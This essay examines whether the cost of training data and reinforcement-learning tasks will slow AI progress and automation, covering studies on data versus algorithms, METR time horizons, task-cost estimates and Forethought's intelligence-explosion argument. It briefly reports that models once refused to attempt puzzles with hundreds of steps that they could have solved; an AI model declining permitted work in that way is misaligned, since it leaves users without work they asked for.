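The small scale is a more serious limitation. A training run of 10²⁷ operations, the size that Transformer discusses, is 100 million times larger than the largest in the experiment. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from having low-quality text filtered out. A large model can learn from plenty of mediocre text, and strict filtering may leave so little that it has to train on the same pages dozens of times. Large runs also benefit from recipe changes whose effects don't show up in a small experiment,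 such as methods that keep training stable or within memory limits. Patel and Han accept these points and don't conclude that work on models mattered little.

The benchmarks probably favour some collections over others, because they consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile, which includes medical papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than the older and much smaller OpenWebText. It might well have ranked higher if the benchmarks had tested writing programs or reading patents.

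Most of the collections were also selections from the same crawl of the web. The experiment therefore shows that choosing text well saves a lot of computing, but it did not test expert-made tasks or synthetic data. Selection is fairly cheap, so developers seem to have absorbed the cost of this part of the data problem through engineering. They can't repeat these gains indefinitely, because a fixed body of text contains a limited amount of good material.

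Two other studies appear to give the credit to something else.

| Study | Period | Measure of progress | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Computing needed for a given score on easy benchmarks | 12.0-fold gain from text, 3.7-fold from recipes |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Computing needed for a given accuracy in predicting text | 3,360-fold gain from algorithms |
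| Mertens and colleagues | October 2022–March 2025 | Scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark | Computing explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier |

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a modern model one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed. Most improvements saved less than half the computing. The large gains came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, older networks that read text one word at a time, to the transformers behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it reads. Together they account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale.

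The 3,360-fold gain applies at the scale of a notable 2023 model, and at 10¹⁶ operations the gain could be only about 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues trained only small models, and Epoch AI has criticised an earlier version of the calculation for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The 3,360-fold figure is therefore much less certain than the finding that some improvements help large models more than small ones.

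The 3,360-fold and 3.7-fold figures are compatible because they cover different changes. Patel and Han's period begins after the 2017 switch to transformers, so even their oldest recipe used a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. One of their two large "algorithmic" gains consisted mainly of training models on more text for their size, so the algorithmic and data categories overlap.

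The studies disagree about how much better text helps at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of web collections at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations, in which most older ones were within a factor of three of one another. Its researchers claimed a tenfold gain for their own new collection. If the benefit shrinks from twelvefold to threefold as models grow, better selection matters much less to leading companies than Patel and Han's headline figure suggests. Someone would have to repeat their experiment with much larger models to settle this.

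In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 released models to estimate how much of each model's score came from its computing, progress shared by the whole field, advantages specific to its developer, and features of the individual model. Using ten times as much computing multiplied the odds implied by a score by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 30% to about 49%.

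The computing used for the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold during the study period, which multiplies the odds by about 19. Shared technical progress was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in computing, which doubles the odds. Developers at the frontier therefore improved performance mostly by using more computing. Technique mattered much more for cheaper models, and the computing that major developers needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold.

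Data could still have mattered despite this result. Mertens and colleagues calculated each model's computing by multiplying its parameters by its training tokens, so a developer that doubled its text also doubled its computing. If developers had split the 5,000-fold growth in computing evenly between parameters and text, they would have used about 70 times as much text. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a well-funded company's chips from the effect of the extra text those chips allowed it to use. It also counts good datasets among a developer's own advantages.

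It also ends in March 2025, before reinforcement learning took up so much of developers' computing power. Epoch AI notes that models have since improved without much growth in the computing power used to train them, and thinks better data probably explains more of this than algorithms that work best at scale. It guesses that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to 50-fold.

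Some recent evidence favours algorithms as the source of recent gains. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computing power, for roughly $500,000. Magic credits algorithmic efficiency, but a fair comparison would require training both recipes on the same text. The sources of recent gains remain disputed, and none of these studies compared AI progress with what would have happened if good data had been more plentiful.

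### Longer tasks have not slowed the trend

Reinforcement learning should be a better test of whether data costs are slowing AI progress. Longer tasks cost more to build and attempt, but the grade at the end provides no more information than the grade on a shorter task. Progress should therefore slow as tasks get longer if nothing else changes.

The expected slowdown could be large. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a developer's computing power grew at that rate while its tasks became seven times longer each year, and the computing needed per attempt grew in proportion, the developer could run only about a third as many attempts after one year and about an eighth as many after two.

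METR's time horizon measurements show AI progress speeding up. In its original dataset, the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In the updated trend since 2023, it doubles every 131 days, or a little over four months. METR's results imply a doubling roughly every four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about every three months for those from 2025 alone.

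The faster trend seems to have continued into 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in late 2025. Six months later, the best model would have reached just under 10 hours at the old rate, or about 17 hours at one doubling every three and a half months. By May 2026, the best models were at the limit of what METR could measure reliably, about 16 hours. In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg charts METR's results for 26 models up to April 2026 and also describes the growth as exponential.

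These measurements have wide margins of error. METR also warns that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes, and most of them involve software, where AI developers have focused much of their effort. But the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, so METR's choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole acceleration.

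Reliability may be improving more slowly. One reader of METR's data pointed out that the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time seemed to grow rapidly up to OpenAI's o3 and then return to its earlier pace. If later measurements confirm this, it would be the closest thing to a slowdown in the time-horizon record. It would also matter to users, because someone has to check all the work of a model that fails half the time.

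In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke suggests several reasons why the expected slowdown hasn't appeared, including that developers get more out of the same chips. Goedecke retells a story that an early GPT-4 training run added up many small numbers in a format that was too imprecise. Fixing such mistakes might save enough computing to allow much longer attempts. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much computing such errors wasted.

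Another suggestion is that long tasks require persistence and familiarity with tools as well as intelligence. Goedecke gives the example of puzzles with hundreds of steps, which models failed because they refused to try, even though they could write a program to solve them. Training on longer attempts may have taught models to keep going, which would help with every kind of long task at once.

Goedecke also argues that people are poor judges of intelligence close to or above their own, so AI progress may have slowed without anyone noticing. That could explain why impressions differ, but not the time horizons, which depend on scored tasks and measured or estimated human working times.

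Higher spending is the simplest explanation. Developers could at first expand reinforcement learning cheaply, and Mercor's customers more than doubled their spending on data within a year. But the estimated cost of a task at the limit of what models can do rises even faster, so that increase alone would buy fewer such tasks. Developers must have made up the difference by using shorter tasks, reusing environments, generating tasks automatically, and relying on skills that models carried over from one task to another.

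On this evidence, developers have absorbed the cost of longer tasks, but partly through temporary measures. One analysis of METR's January update predicted that growth would return to one doubling every seven months by the end of 2026, as reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing, but the figures up to May don't show that yet.

### Work that is easy to check and work that isn't

A shortage of data could affect only some kinds of work and not be visible in the average trend. If corrections are the limit, models should improve fastest where corrections are cheap and reliable. Progress in mathematics with machine-checked proofs fits this prediction very well.

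On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than 4,700 hours to read at one line per second. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

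A month earlier, Axiom Math had announced a machine-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. The company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which finished in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments. These agents had a human proof to follow, whereas the Riemann hypothesis required a new one. In both projects, mathematicians did not have to grade each step because the checker did.

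AI has also spread quickly through ordinary mathematical research. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledged using language models. These figures measure disclosed use, so they are weak evidence of the quality of AI's work, and some of the increase may come from researchers disclosing their use more often.

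Ease of checking only partly explains why AI progress has been uneven. On Epoch AI's scales, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering in September 2026, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering. Software is also fairly easy to check, so the companies' choices of what to train on probably matter too.

Mertens and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier models. Shared technical progress had the same effect as 11 times more computing on a test of difficult maths problems, compared with 7.5 times on MMLU-Pro. Both tests are easy to grade, so the difference suggests a deliberate focus on mathematics. A company could in principle do the same in another field if it had suitable tasks.

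AI has made less progress on work that is harder to check, including the earlier examples of philosophical arguments, maintainable code and answers graded by rubric. Leading models also often do poor work when asked to carry out an original research project from start to finish.

None of these results shows that progress on such work has stopped. A model can improve for years and still produce work that isn't good enough to use. Users who record only whether they could use the result will see none of that improvement.

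In a study posted to an online forum in August 2026, a researcher tested this idea by asking 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. In the experiment, a small image-recognition program has to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two players take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. A search program chooses their moves.

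Each model made three attempts, and the researcher checked each attempt against 14 requirements. Judged as a whole, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5:

- **GPT-3.5** defined the digit classifier correctly but made other basic mistakes, such as having the players choose pixels at random.
- **GPT-4 Turbo** left placeholders where the hardest parts of the program should have been.
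- **o1** built a proper search and debate in one of its three attempts.
- **GPT-4.1 and o3** came close but made subtle errors. In one case, a missing minus sign turned the opponents into partners.
- **GPT-5.6** substantially reproduced the experiment in all three attempts.

The researcher argues that the task would have looked impossible to check automatically in 2023 because of the models' attempts, not the task itself. The attempts were so bad that a grader could hardly have told them apart. Once models could produce partial solutions, a grader could use the same 14 requirements to tell better attempts from worse ones.

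This suggests that some work that now looks too vague to train on will become trainable as models improve, even without better grading. Today's poor results on research therefore may not reflect a permanent barrier.

But the study covers only one task, and that task was unusually convenient because the original paper had already described the experiment, so someone who knew the subject could list what a correct version needed. Nobody has an equivalent list for a good research idea or for the furniture maker's strategy memo. Better attempts might make it easier for experts to say why one memo is better than another, but the experts still wouldn't know whether the shops in Poland will make money.

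AI has so far advanced unevenly because some tasks are harder to check than others. If models keep making partial progress on research and writing, they may turn out to be only a few years behind in those areas. To find out, developers would have to score partial progress on many such tasks, and an expert would first have to write the list of requirements for most of them.

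## Will data costs delay the automation of AI research and other work?

Data costs will probably delay automation by years for rare, private and slow-to-judge work, and by much less for common office work and AI research. Building training tasks for every occupation might cost $9 billion or $180 billion, depending mostly on how far skills carry over between tasks. AI companies could eventually afford either sum, but they may find it harder to get data that nobody has recorded or that its owners won't share.

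### A price for every occupation

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, covers 894 occupations and 17,951 kinds of work, or about 20 per occupation, as Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, count them. Round up to 900 occupations, and suppose a developer buys 5,000 training tasks for each at $2,000, the top of the usual price range. The bill is

$$900 \times 5{,}000 \times \$2{,}000 = \$9 \text{ billion}$$

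With 100,000 tasks per occupation, the total cost is $180 billion. AI companies now pay data suppliers roughly $7 billion a year. At that rate, the smaller total equals a little over one year of spending and the larger total about 26 years.

Neither task count comes from a measurement. With 5,000 tasks, a model would get about 250 exercises in each kind of work, and with 100,000 it would get about 5,000. The price per task is also uncertain because it depends on the task's length. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, said in a talk published by Sequoia Capital, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, that developers mostly don't yet train agents on work that takes over ten hours. He said they will soon need tasks of 100 or even 1,000 hours. At $550 per hour of task length, a 100-hour task costs $55,000. If 5% of the tasks in the $9 billion estimate were that long,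 they would cost more than all the others combined.

The estimate also covers only work that a model can practise in software. Tomei and Klein Teeselink used a language model to rate every kind of work in O*NET, and 40.7% were rated as needing a body. Leaving those out would cut the $9 billion to about $5.3 billion, but physical jobs such as dishwashing and stonemasonry would not be automated.

Suppliers would have to grow a great deal to build so many tasks. Foody said that Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026. If each task takes ten hours to make, they would need four and a half years at that pace to complete the 45 million hours of work implied by the smaller estimate, and 90 years for the larger one.

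Transfer between tasks can close most of the gap between the two estimates. Suppose each occupation really does need 100,000 tasks, but a share *s* of them teach skills that every occupation uses, such as searching files or noticing a contradiction. The developer builds those once and the rest 900 times:

$$\text{cost} = \left(s + 900(1-s)\right) \times 100{,}000 \times \$2{,}000$$

| Share of tasks that teach common skills | Total cost |
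|---|---|
| 0% | $180 billion |
| 50% | $90 billion |
| 95% | $9.2 billion |
| 99% | $2.0 billion |

### Do skills carry over?

Reinforcement learning seems to teach both general habits and tricks that work in only one setting. According to *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), Qian and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained this way handled unfamiliar software tools better than models trained to imitate demonstrations.

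*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo et al., 2026) tested transfer more systematically and found much less of it. The study trained small Qwen models separately in each of five simple settings (a web shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world), then tested each model in the other four. The models with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 41 points in the setting where they were trained and 3.4 points in the others.

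The individual results behind the average vary widely. Practice with the search engine raised the web-shop score by 18 points, because the model had learned to write better queries. Practice in the grid world lowered that score from about 29 to 10, because the grid world lists the available actions at every step and the model had come to depend on the list.

Within one setting, skills carried over very well. Models that practised only the easy web-shop tasks gained 60 points on the hard ones. Models also kept nearly all of an old skill while learning a new one. A developer may therefore need fewer tasks per setting than the estimates assume, but a great many settings. The finding by He et al. that new environments help more than new tasks supports this.

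Mehta and colleagues, who work for Surge AI, a company that sells training environments, got stronger transfer from a more realistic environment. They trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 customer-support tasks set in a fictional computer-parts shop. The model improved by 11.4 points on new tasks in the same shop and by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks. The largest outside gain was on a test of retail customer service, which is similar to the training tasks.

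Training on machine-made tasks can also improve a model's performance on other tasks. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports gains of 7.8 and 9.8 points on two outside benchmarks after training on about 2,000 synthetic tasks. In *AgentMercury* (2026), a small model trained in synthetic business settings improved in seven of eight business fields it had not been trained on and got worse in the eighth. Foody described a training run on 1,800 tasks that raised a model's score in corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6% and also improved its results on OpenAI's GDPval. Computing for the run cost about $500,000, or $280 per task.

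These projects differ from Xi and colleagues' experiment in model size, realism and the number of settings, so we can't tell which of these caused the different results. Most of the outside tests also required software tools, as the training did. Cheap adjustments may help too. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that adding irrelevant details to what a model sees during training made its skills carry over better.

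Training a model in one subject can improve its performance in others, but the effect varies by subject. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares maths, code, general reasoning and database queries by calculating a minimum accuracy that a model should reach on new problems. Training in one subject raised the minimum for another in 9 of 12 pairings, and training in maths raised it for all three other subjects. But the minimum for database queries stayed below 13% after training in any other subject. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) concludes that transfer is strong in maths, code and science because they are common in pretraining text, and minimal in rarer subjects such as abstract logic. If the same is true of occupations, those with little published text will need more training tasks of their own, and tasks for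 those occupations are also the hardest to find.

For the cost of expert data, the most important kind of transfer is from work that is easy to check to work that isn't. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that transfer was stronger from chat to maths than from maths to chat. Models trained on ordinary chat prompts, with a reward model as the grader, improved at maths almost as much as models trained on maths. This is encouraging for developers who have a decent reward model for open-ended work, but it doesn't show that cheap maths problems can replace one. The experiments also used small models and single answers, not long projects.

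All these studies may be too small to settle the question. Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* predicts that models will transfer skills broadly to new tasks only after training on tens of thousands of years' worth of tasks, much as GPT-3 gained its range of abilities once its training text was large and varied enough. If this means the time people would need to do the tasks, 10,000 working years is 20 million hours, which would cost $11 billion at $550 an hour. Mechanize proposes to save money by having models recreate existing software, so that their work can be checked against the original's behaviour. Mechanize sells training environments, and nobody has published a test of its prediction.

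### The case that data will set the pace

Will DePue expects AI companies to spend over $100 billion a year on data by 2030. Starting from $7 billion in 2026, spending would have to nearly double every year. Mercor's sales have grown faster than that, so the forecast is conceivable, but few markets grow that fast for four years.

DePue regards the web as a one-time subsidy. DePue argues that models are weak where data is private, expensive or was never written down, and that with equally good data, they would be as good at accounting or law as they are at software. DePue concludes that the speed of automation will depend directly on how fast people can collect data about the economy. Closing even the last few gaps could be worth a lot of money, because a system that does 99% of a job still needs a person standing by.

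The spending forecast is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. At $2,000 per task, a budget of $100 billion a year would buy 50 million tasks, so the industry could cover the estimated $180 billion in under two years. Data would delay automation for longer only if suppliers couldn't make that many good tasks or if some of the necessary data isn't for sale.

Suppliers might well struggle to hire enough experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that there are "only so many top red teamers" (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), and that anyone who tries to expand too quickly will "just produce slop". The founders who told Barber and Denain that experts are easy to find were probably thinking of larger professions.

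*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that much of the data needed to automate work doesn't exist. Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. The web is full of advice about raising money from investors or negotiating with an armed group, but it has few step-by-step records of how anyone did it. Reed compares training on such advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Code is an exception, because the text is the work itself.

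Reed thinks neither more efficient learning nor simulation would solve this. Even a thousandfold improvement in learning efficiency is useless when there is no relevant data. An AI confined to a data centre couldn't tell whether its simulated practice was improving its real skill. People also reveal what they want only by acting in a real market, so somebody has to open a shop to find out whether Polish customers want the furniture maker's tables.

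To show how much data is missing, Reed imagines developing coding models if the internet had never existed, and guesses that it would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. At $105 an hour, ten billion hours would cost about $1 trillion for that one field. The next field would probably cost less, since models can already read, reason and program.

One of Reed's examples undermines the argument. Models write well about the card game Dominion but don't play it very well, which does show that advice is a poor substitute for practice. But Dominion has fixed rules, so a computer could run millions of games and score them perfectly. Reed's argument is stronger for work whose results depend on other people. Even there, new managers have usually only read about management, yet they learn by doing it. A lack of records therefore prevents AI from learning such work in advance, but it could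 still learn on the job. Reed would largely agree, since the essay concludes that AI will need to work in the real economy before it becomes superhuman at most things.

### Forethought's reply on AI research

Forethought answered arguments of this kind in a September 2026 essay. The essay predicts that developers will automate AI research, AI will then improve its own software very rapidly, and the resulting systems will learn the rest of the economy's work.

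Forethought concedes that data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most of what researchers do. Developers have plenty of code to train on but very little data that demonstrates research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments to run.

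Money shouldn't be a serious obstacle. Training data for a single occupation would cost $200 million for 100,000 tasks at $2,000 each, or $2 billion at $20,000 each. Even the higher figure is about a tenth of OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026, and AI companies already employ the experts needed for AI research tasks. Getting the feedback needed to correct a model is harder, because the value of a research direction or a strategy memo may become clear only months later.

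Dwarkesh Patel drew a gloomier conclusion from what AI companies buy. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he pointed out that automating an AI researcher does not require teaching a model to make consultants' slides. If companies are paying for such training anyway, they presumably expect models to keep generalising badly. A simpler explanation is that customers will pay now for models that can make slides.

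Once AI can do as much research as a company's human staff, Forethought expects a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing many more chips. It doesn't expect this to require growing amounts of data. Better software lets developers reach the same ability with less data, and researchers can use one dataset in many experiments.

Data quality is more of a problem. Developers today mostly train AI on examples of skills that people already have. OpenAI's Project Mercury, for example, reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Once AI matched the best experts, it would have no one better to copy. To improve further, it would have to create better examples than any it had seen, perhaps by thinking about each one for far longer. Forethought thinks this will be harder but possible, because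 checking a solution is often easier than finding one. This is clearly true of formal proofs, but much less true of work that depends on research taste.

New techniques also lack training data. Models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs, and could not have learned it nearly as well from the original paper. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. Forethought calls the cost of making up for this a "paradigm tax". AI could write its own tutorials, but that uses computing power, and models often learn less from model-written text than from human text. Companies might also avoid promising ideas that would be expensive to teach to models.

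Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

### Slower at every stage, but still accelerating?

Forethought also claims that data problems would slow each step, but that progress would still speed up. In its example, AI would need 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. With data problems, these stages would take 6 months and 1.5 months. Both are 50% longer, but the second still takes a quarter as long as the first.

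The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the handicap stays the same. If stage *n* would take *T*ₙ months and data problems multiply that by *k*ₙ, progress speeds up only when

$$\frac{k_{n+1}}{k_n} < \frac{T_n}{T_{n+1}}$$

The table adds a further stage of a quarter of a month to Forethought's example.

| Handicap | Successive stages, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 1, 0.25 | 5.3 |
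| 1.5 at every stage | 6, 1.5, 0.4 | 7.9 |
| 1.5, then doubling | 6, 3, 1.5 | 10.5 |
| 1.5, then quadrupling | 6, 6, 6 | 18 |

In this example, progress stops accelerating only if the handicap quadruples at each stage, which seems unlikely. But the example starts with an extremely fast acceleration. If the stages would otherwise take 4, 3 and 2.25 months, the handicap only has to grow by a third at each stage to stop the acceleration.

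There are reasons to expect some growth. On harder problems, a larger share of the rewards goes to bad attempts, and feedback takes longer to arrive on longer projects. Forethought argues that the paradigm tax is no worse for each new technique than for the one before, since every new technique arrives without a written record. That seems right in the long run, but the earliest inventions will probably resemble today's methods and benefit from what people have already written, so the tax could rise for a while.

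AI's disadvantage from data costs might also shrink, and it would disappear once AI can learn a new idea from a few pages. And if data has been getting steadily harder to improve as it approaches expert level, the pace of past progress already reflects much of the slowdown.

Progress might fail to accelerate even with perfect data. Acceleration requires each doubling of research effort to more than double the efficiency of AI software. The forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts the returns below that threshold after accounting for limited computing power. Forethought acknowledges that some advances work only in larger training runs, which could prevent an intelligence explosion, but it treats this as a shortage of computing power. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*,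 adds that two identical research teams may make the same discovery twice. The forum post calls for experiments that isolate the effect of data, which would be a better guide than any of these models.

A reader of Forethought's essay questioned its order of events. Forethought relies on the explosion to produce AI that learns as efficiently as people do. But research taste has to keep up with a changing field, and acquiring it from a handful of recent results may itself require efficient learning. If so, the explosion can't begin until AI already learns efficiently. Patel made much the same objection in 2025. One reply under Patel's essay was that AI only has to speed up ordinary research by writing code and analysing experiments, which might compress 5 to 15 years of work into one to three. That reply is more convincing if coding, rather than taste, holds researchers back.

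### From AI research to the rest of the economy

Even if AI becomes a much better researcher, it still won't know how to process an insurance claim. But Forethought argues that learning methods transfer to new tasks better than trained models do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, whereas AlphaZero's method produced networks that mastered each game. The transformer was designed for text and also works for images and sound. The human ability to learn evolved among hunter-gatherers, yet people use it to learn string theory. Developers could invent a method using maths and coding problems, test it on video games and accounting software, and repeat this until they found one that worked on everything.

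This is a good answer to anyone who infers from Xi and colleagues' results that future AI will be equally narrow. But AlphaZero could learn Go because the game itself provides a perfect correction signal. A better learning method needs fewer corrections, but it can't create them or make them arrive sooner, so even a brilliant learner would have to wait for the sales figures from Poland. Reed also doubts that AI researchers in a data centre could pick the best learning method without a varied set of real problems to test the options on. Forethought's plan partly meets that objection, since software already offers a huge variety of problems.

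Forethought thinks collecting the remaining data could be quick. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would get over 300 years of experience in every job. Covering 900 occupations would take 900,000 people and about 620 million working hours. Paying them an extra $10 an hour would cost about $6 billion. On this basis, Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. It is less sure that employers would allow the recording.

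### Who will share their data?

A company whose advantage lies in what it knows has a good reason not to let an AI company train on its records, because its competitors can soon pay to use the resulting model. AI suppliers currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

Forethought replies that AI companies could pay more than the data is worth to its owner, because a model can use it across the whole economy. But it also explains why the deal might fail. For example, three firms that supply bread, butter and cheese might earn $1 each. If all three sold their know-how, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, and the firm that held out would take $4 of that because the others needed its product. An equal share of the $9 is only $3, so each firm would rather be the last to sell.

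Some mid-sized companies have accepted Micro1's offers of $100,000 to $2 million for their internal data. Companies that sell for so little presumably don't think this data is the main reason for their success.

Exclusive arrangements are more promising. An AI company could train a model on one firm's data and let only that firm use it. Foody said that custom work, with separate teams for critical customers, is already a large part of Mercor's business. Exclusivity protects the data owner's advantage, but it prevents developers from pooling what they learn, so several firms may pay for much the same tasks. Suppliers usually charge a premium of four to five times for exclusivity, which is a rough guide to the extra cost.

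An AI company can also record its own staff, as Meta tried to do in 2026. In April, it told US employees that a tool called the Model Capability Initiative would log their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and occasionally take screenshots, according to iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*. A spokesperson said models needed real examples of how people use computers. Meta was also about to lay off 10% of its workforce, so employees could easily suspect they were training their replacements.

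More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the tool. By early June, Meta was letting staff pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, 2026). Later that month it suspended the programme because employees' data had become visible across the company (TechSpot, *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible*, 2026). Meta had this much trouble recording its own staff despite having every technical advantage, so recording 900,000 people elsewhere would probably take much longer than four months. European law would make it harder still, because it restricts such monitoring much more than American law does (TechRadar, *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents*).

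Recordings also have limited value for now because, according to Transformer, they are likely to be too unstructured for current training methods to use in raw form. For example, a log of clicks shows that an accountant changed a figure but not why they changed it.

Models that learned on the job would avoid much of this. A reader of DePue's essay suggested that a model could learn inside a customer's own systems, so that the data and the resulting skill both stay there. Patel expects companies to make some progress on this kind of learning soon but to need another 5 to 10 years to match people at it. Patel also expects diminishing returns, because the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a lot but the millionth would rarely see anything new. If so, a modest number of real jobs may cover most of an occupation, which would limit the cost.

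### Common tasks and unusual ones

Patel takes a middle position in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, arguing that developers can train models for common office tasks at a profit but can't prepare a model in advance for jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day. Patel counts software engineering among those jobs, and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

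The all-occupations estimate fits this view well. At 100,000 tasks, covering an occupation costs $200 million. For an occupation with a million workers earning $60,000 a year, that is about 0.3% of their combined annual wages. For one with 2,000 workers at the same salary, it is more than a year and a half of their combined wages, and few developers would pay that much unless most of the skills came free from other training.

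Tomei and Klein Teeselink identified similar jobs. They scored occupations from 0 to 100 by how feasible it is to train AI for them with reinforcement learning. Data entry clerks scored highest, at 71, followed closely by payroll clerks and bookkeepers. Of the eight qualities they rated, variety and the length of the chain of decisions most often lowered a task's score. The scores are based on a language model's judgement, so they are more useful for ranking jobs than for predicting when AI will do them.

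But common jobs also include unusual tasks. Patel describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. The labels might cost only a few thousand dollars, but they would suit one laboratory's way of preparing slides, and the biologist would have a different small problem the next week. Foody adds that most people say 60–70% of their work involves other people, but only about 1% of AI tests measure how well models deal with people.

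Models could automate more unusual work if they transferred skills better between tasks, or if they could learn a laboratory's methods from an afternoon of instruction. Without either improvement, developers can keep training models on the next most common task for as long as it is profitable, but they will not be able to teach some skills this way at any price. For example, a reader of Patel's 2025 essay pointed out that nobody can send 1,000 copies of a model to practise winning 1,000 different wars.
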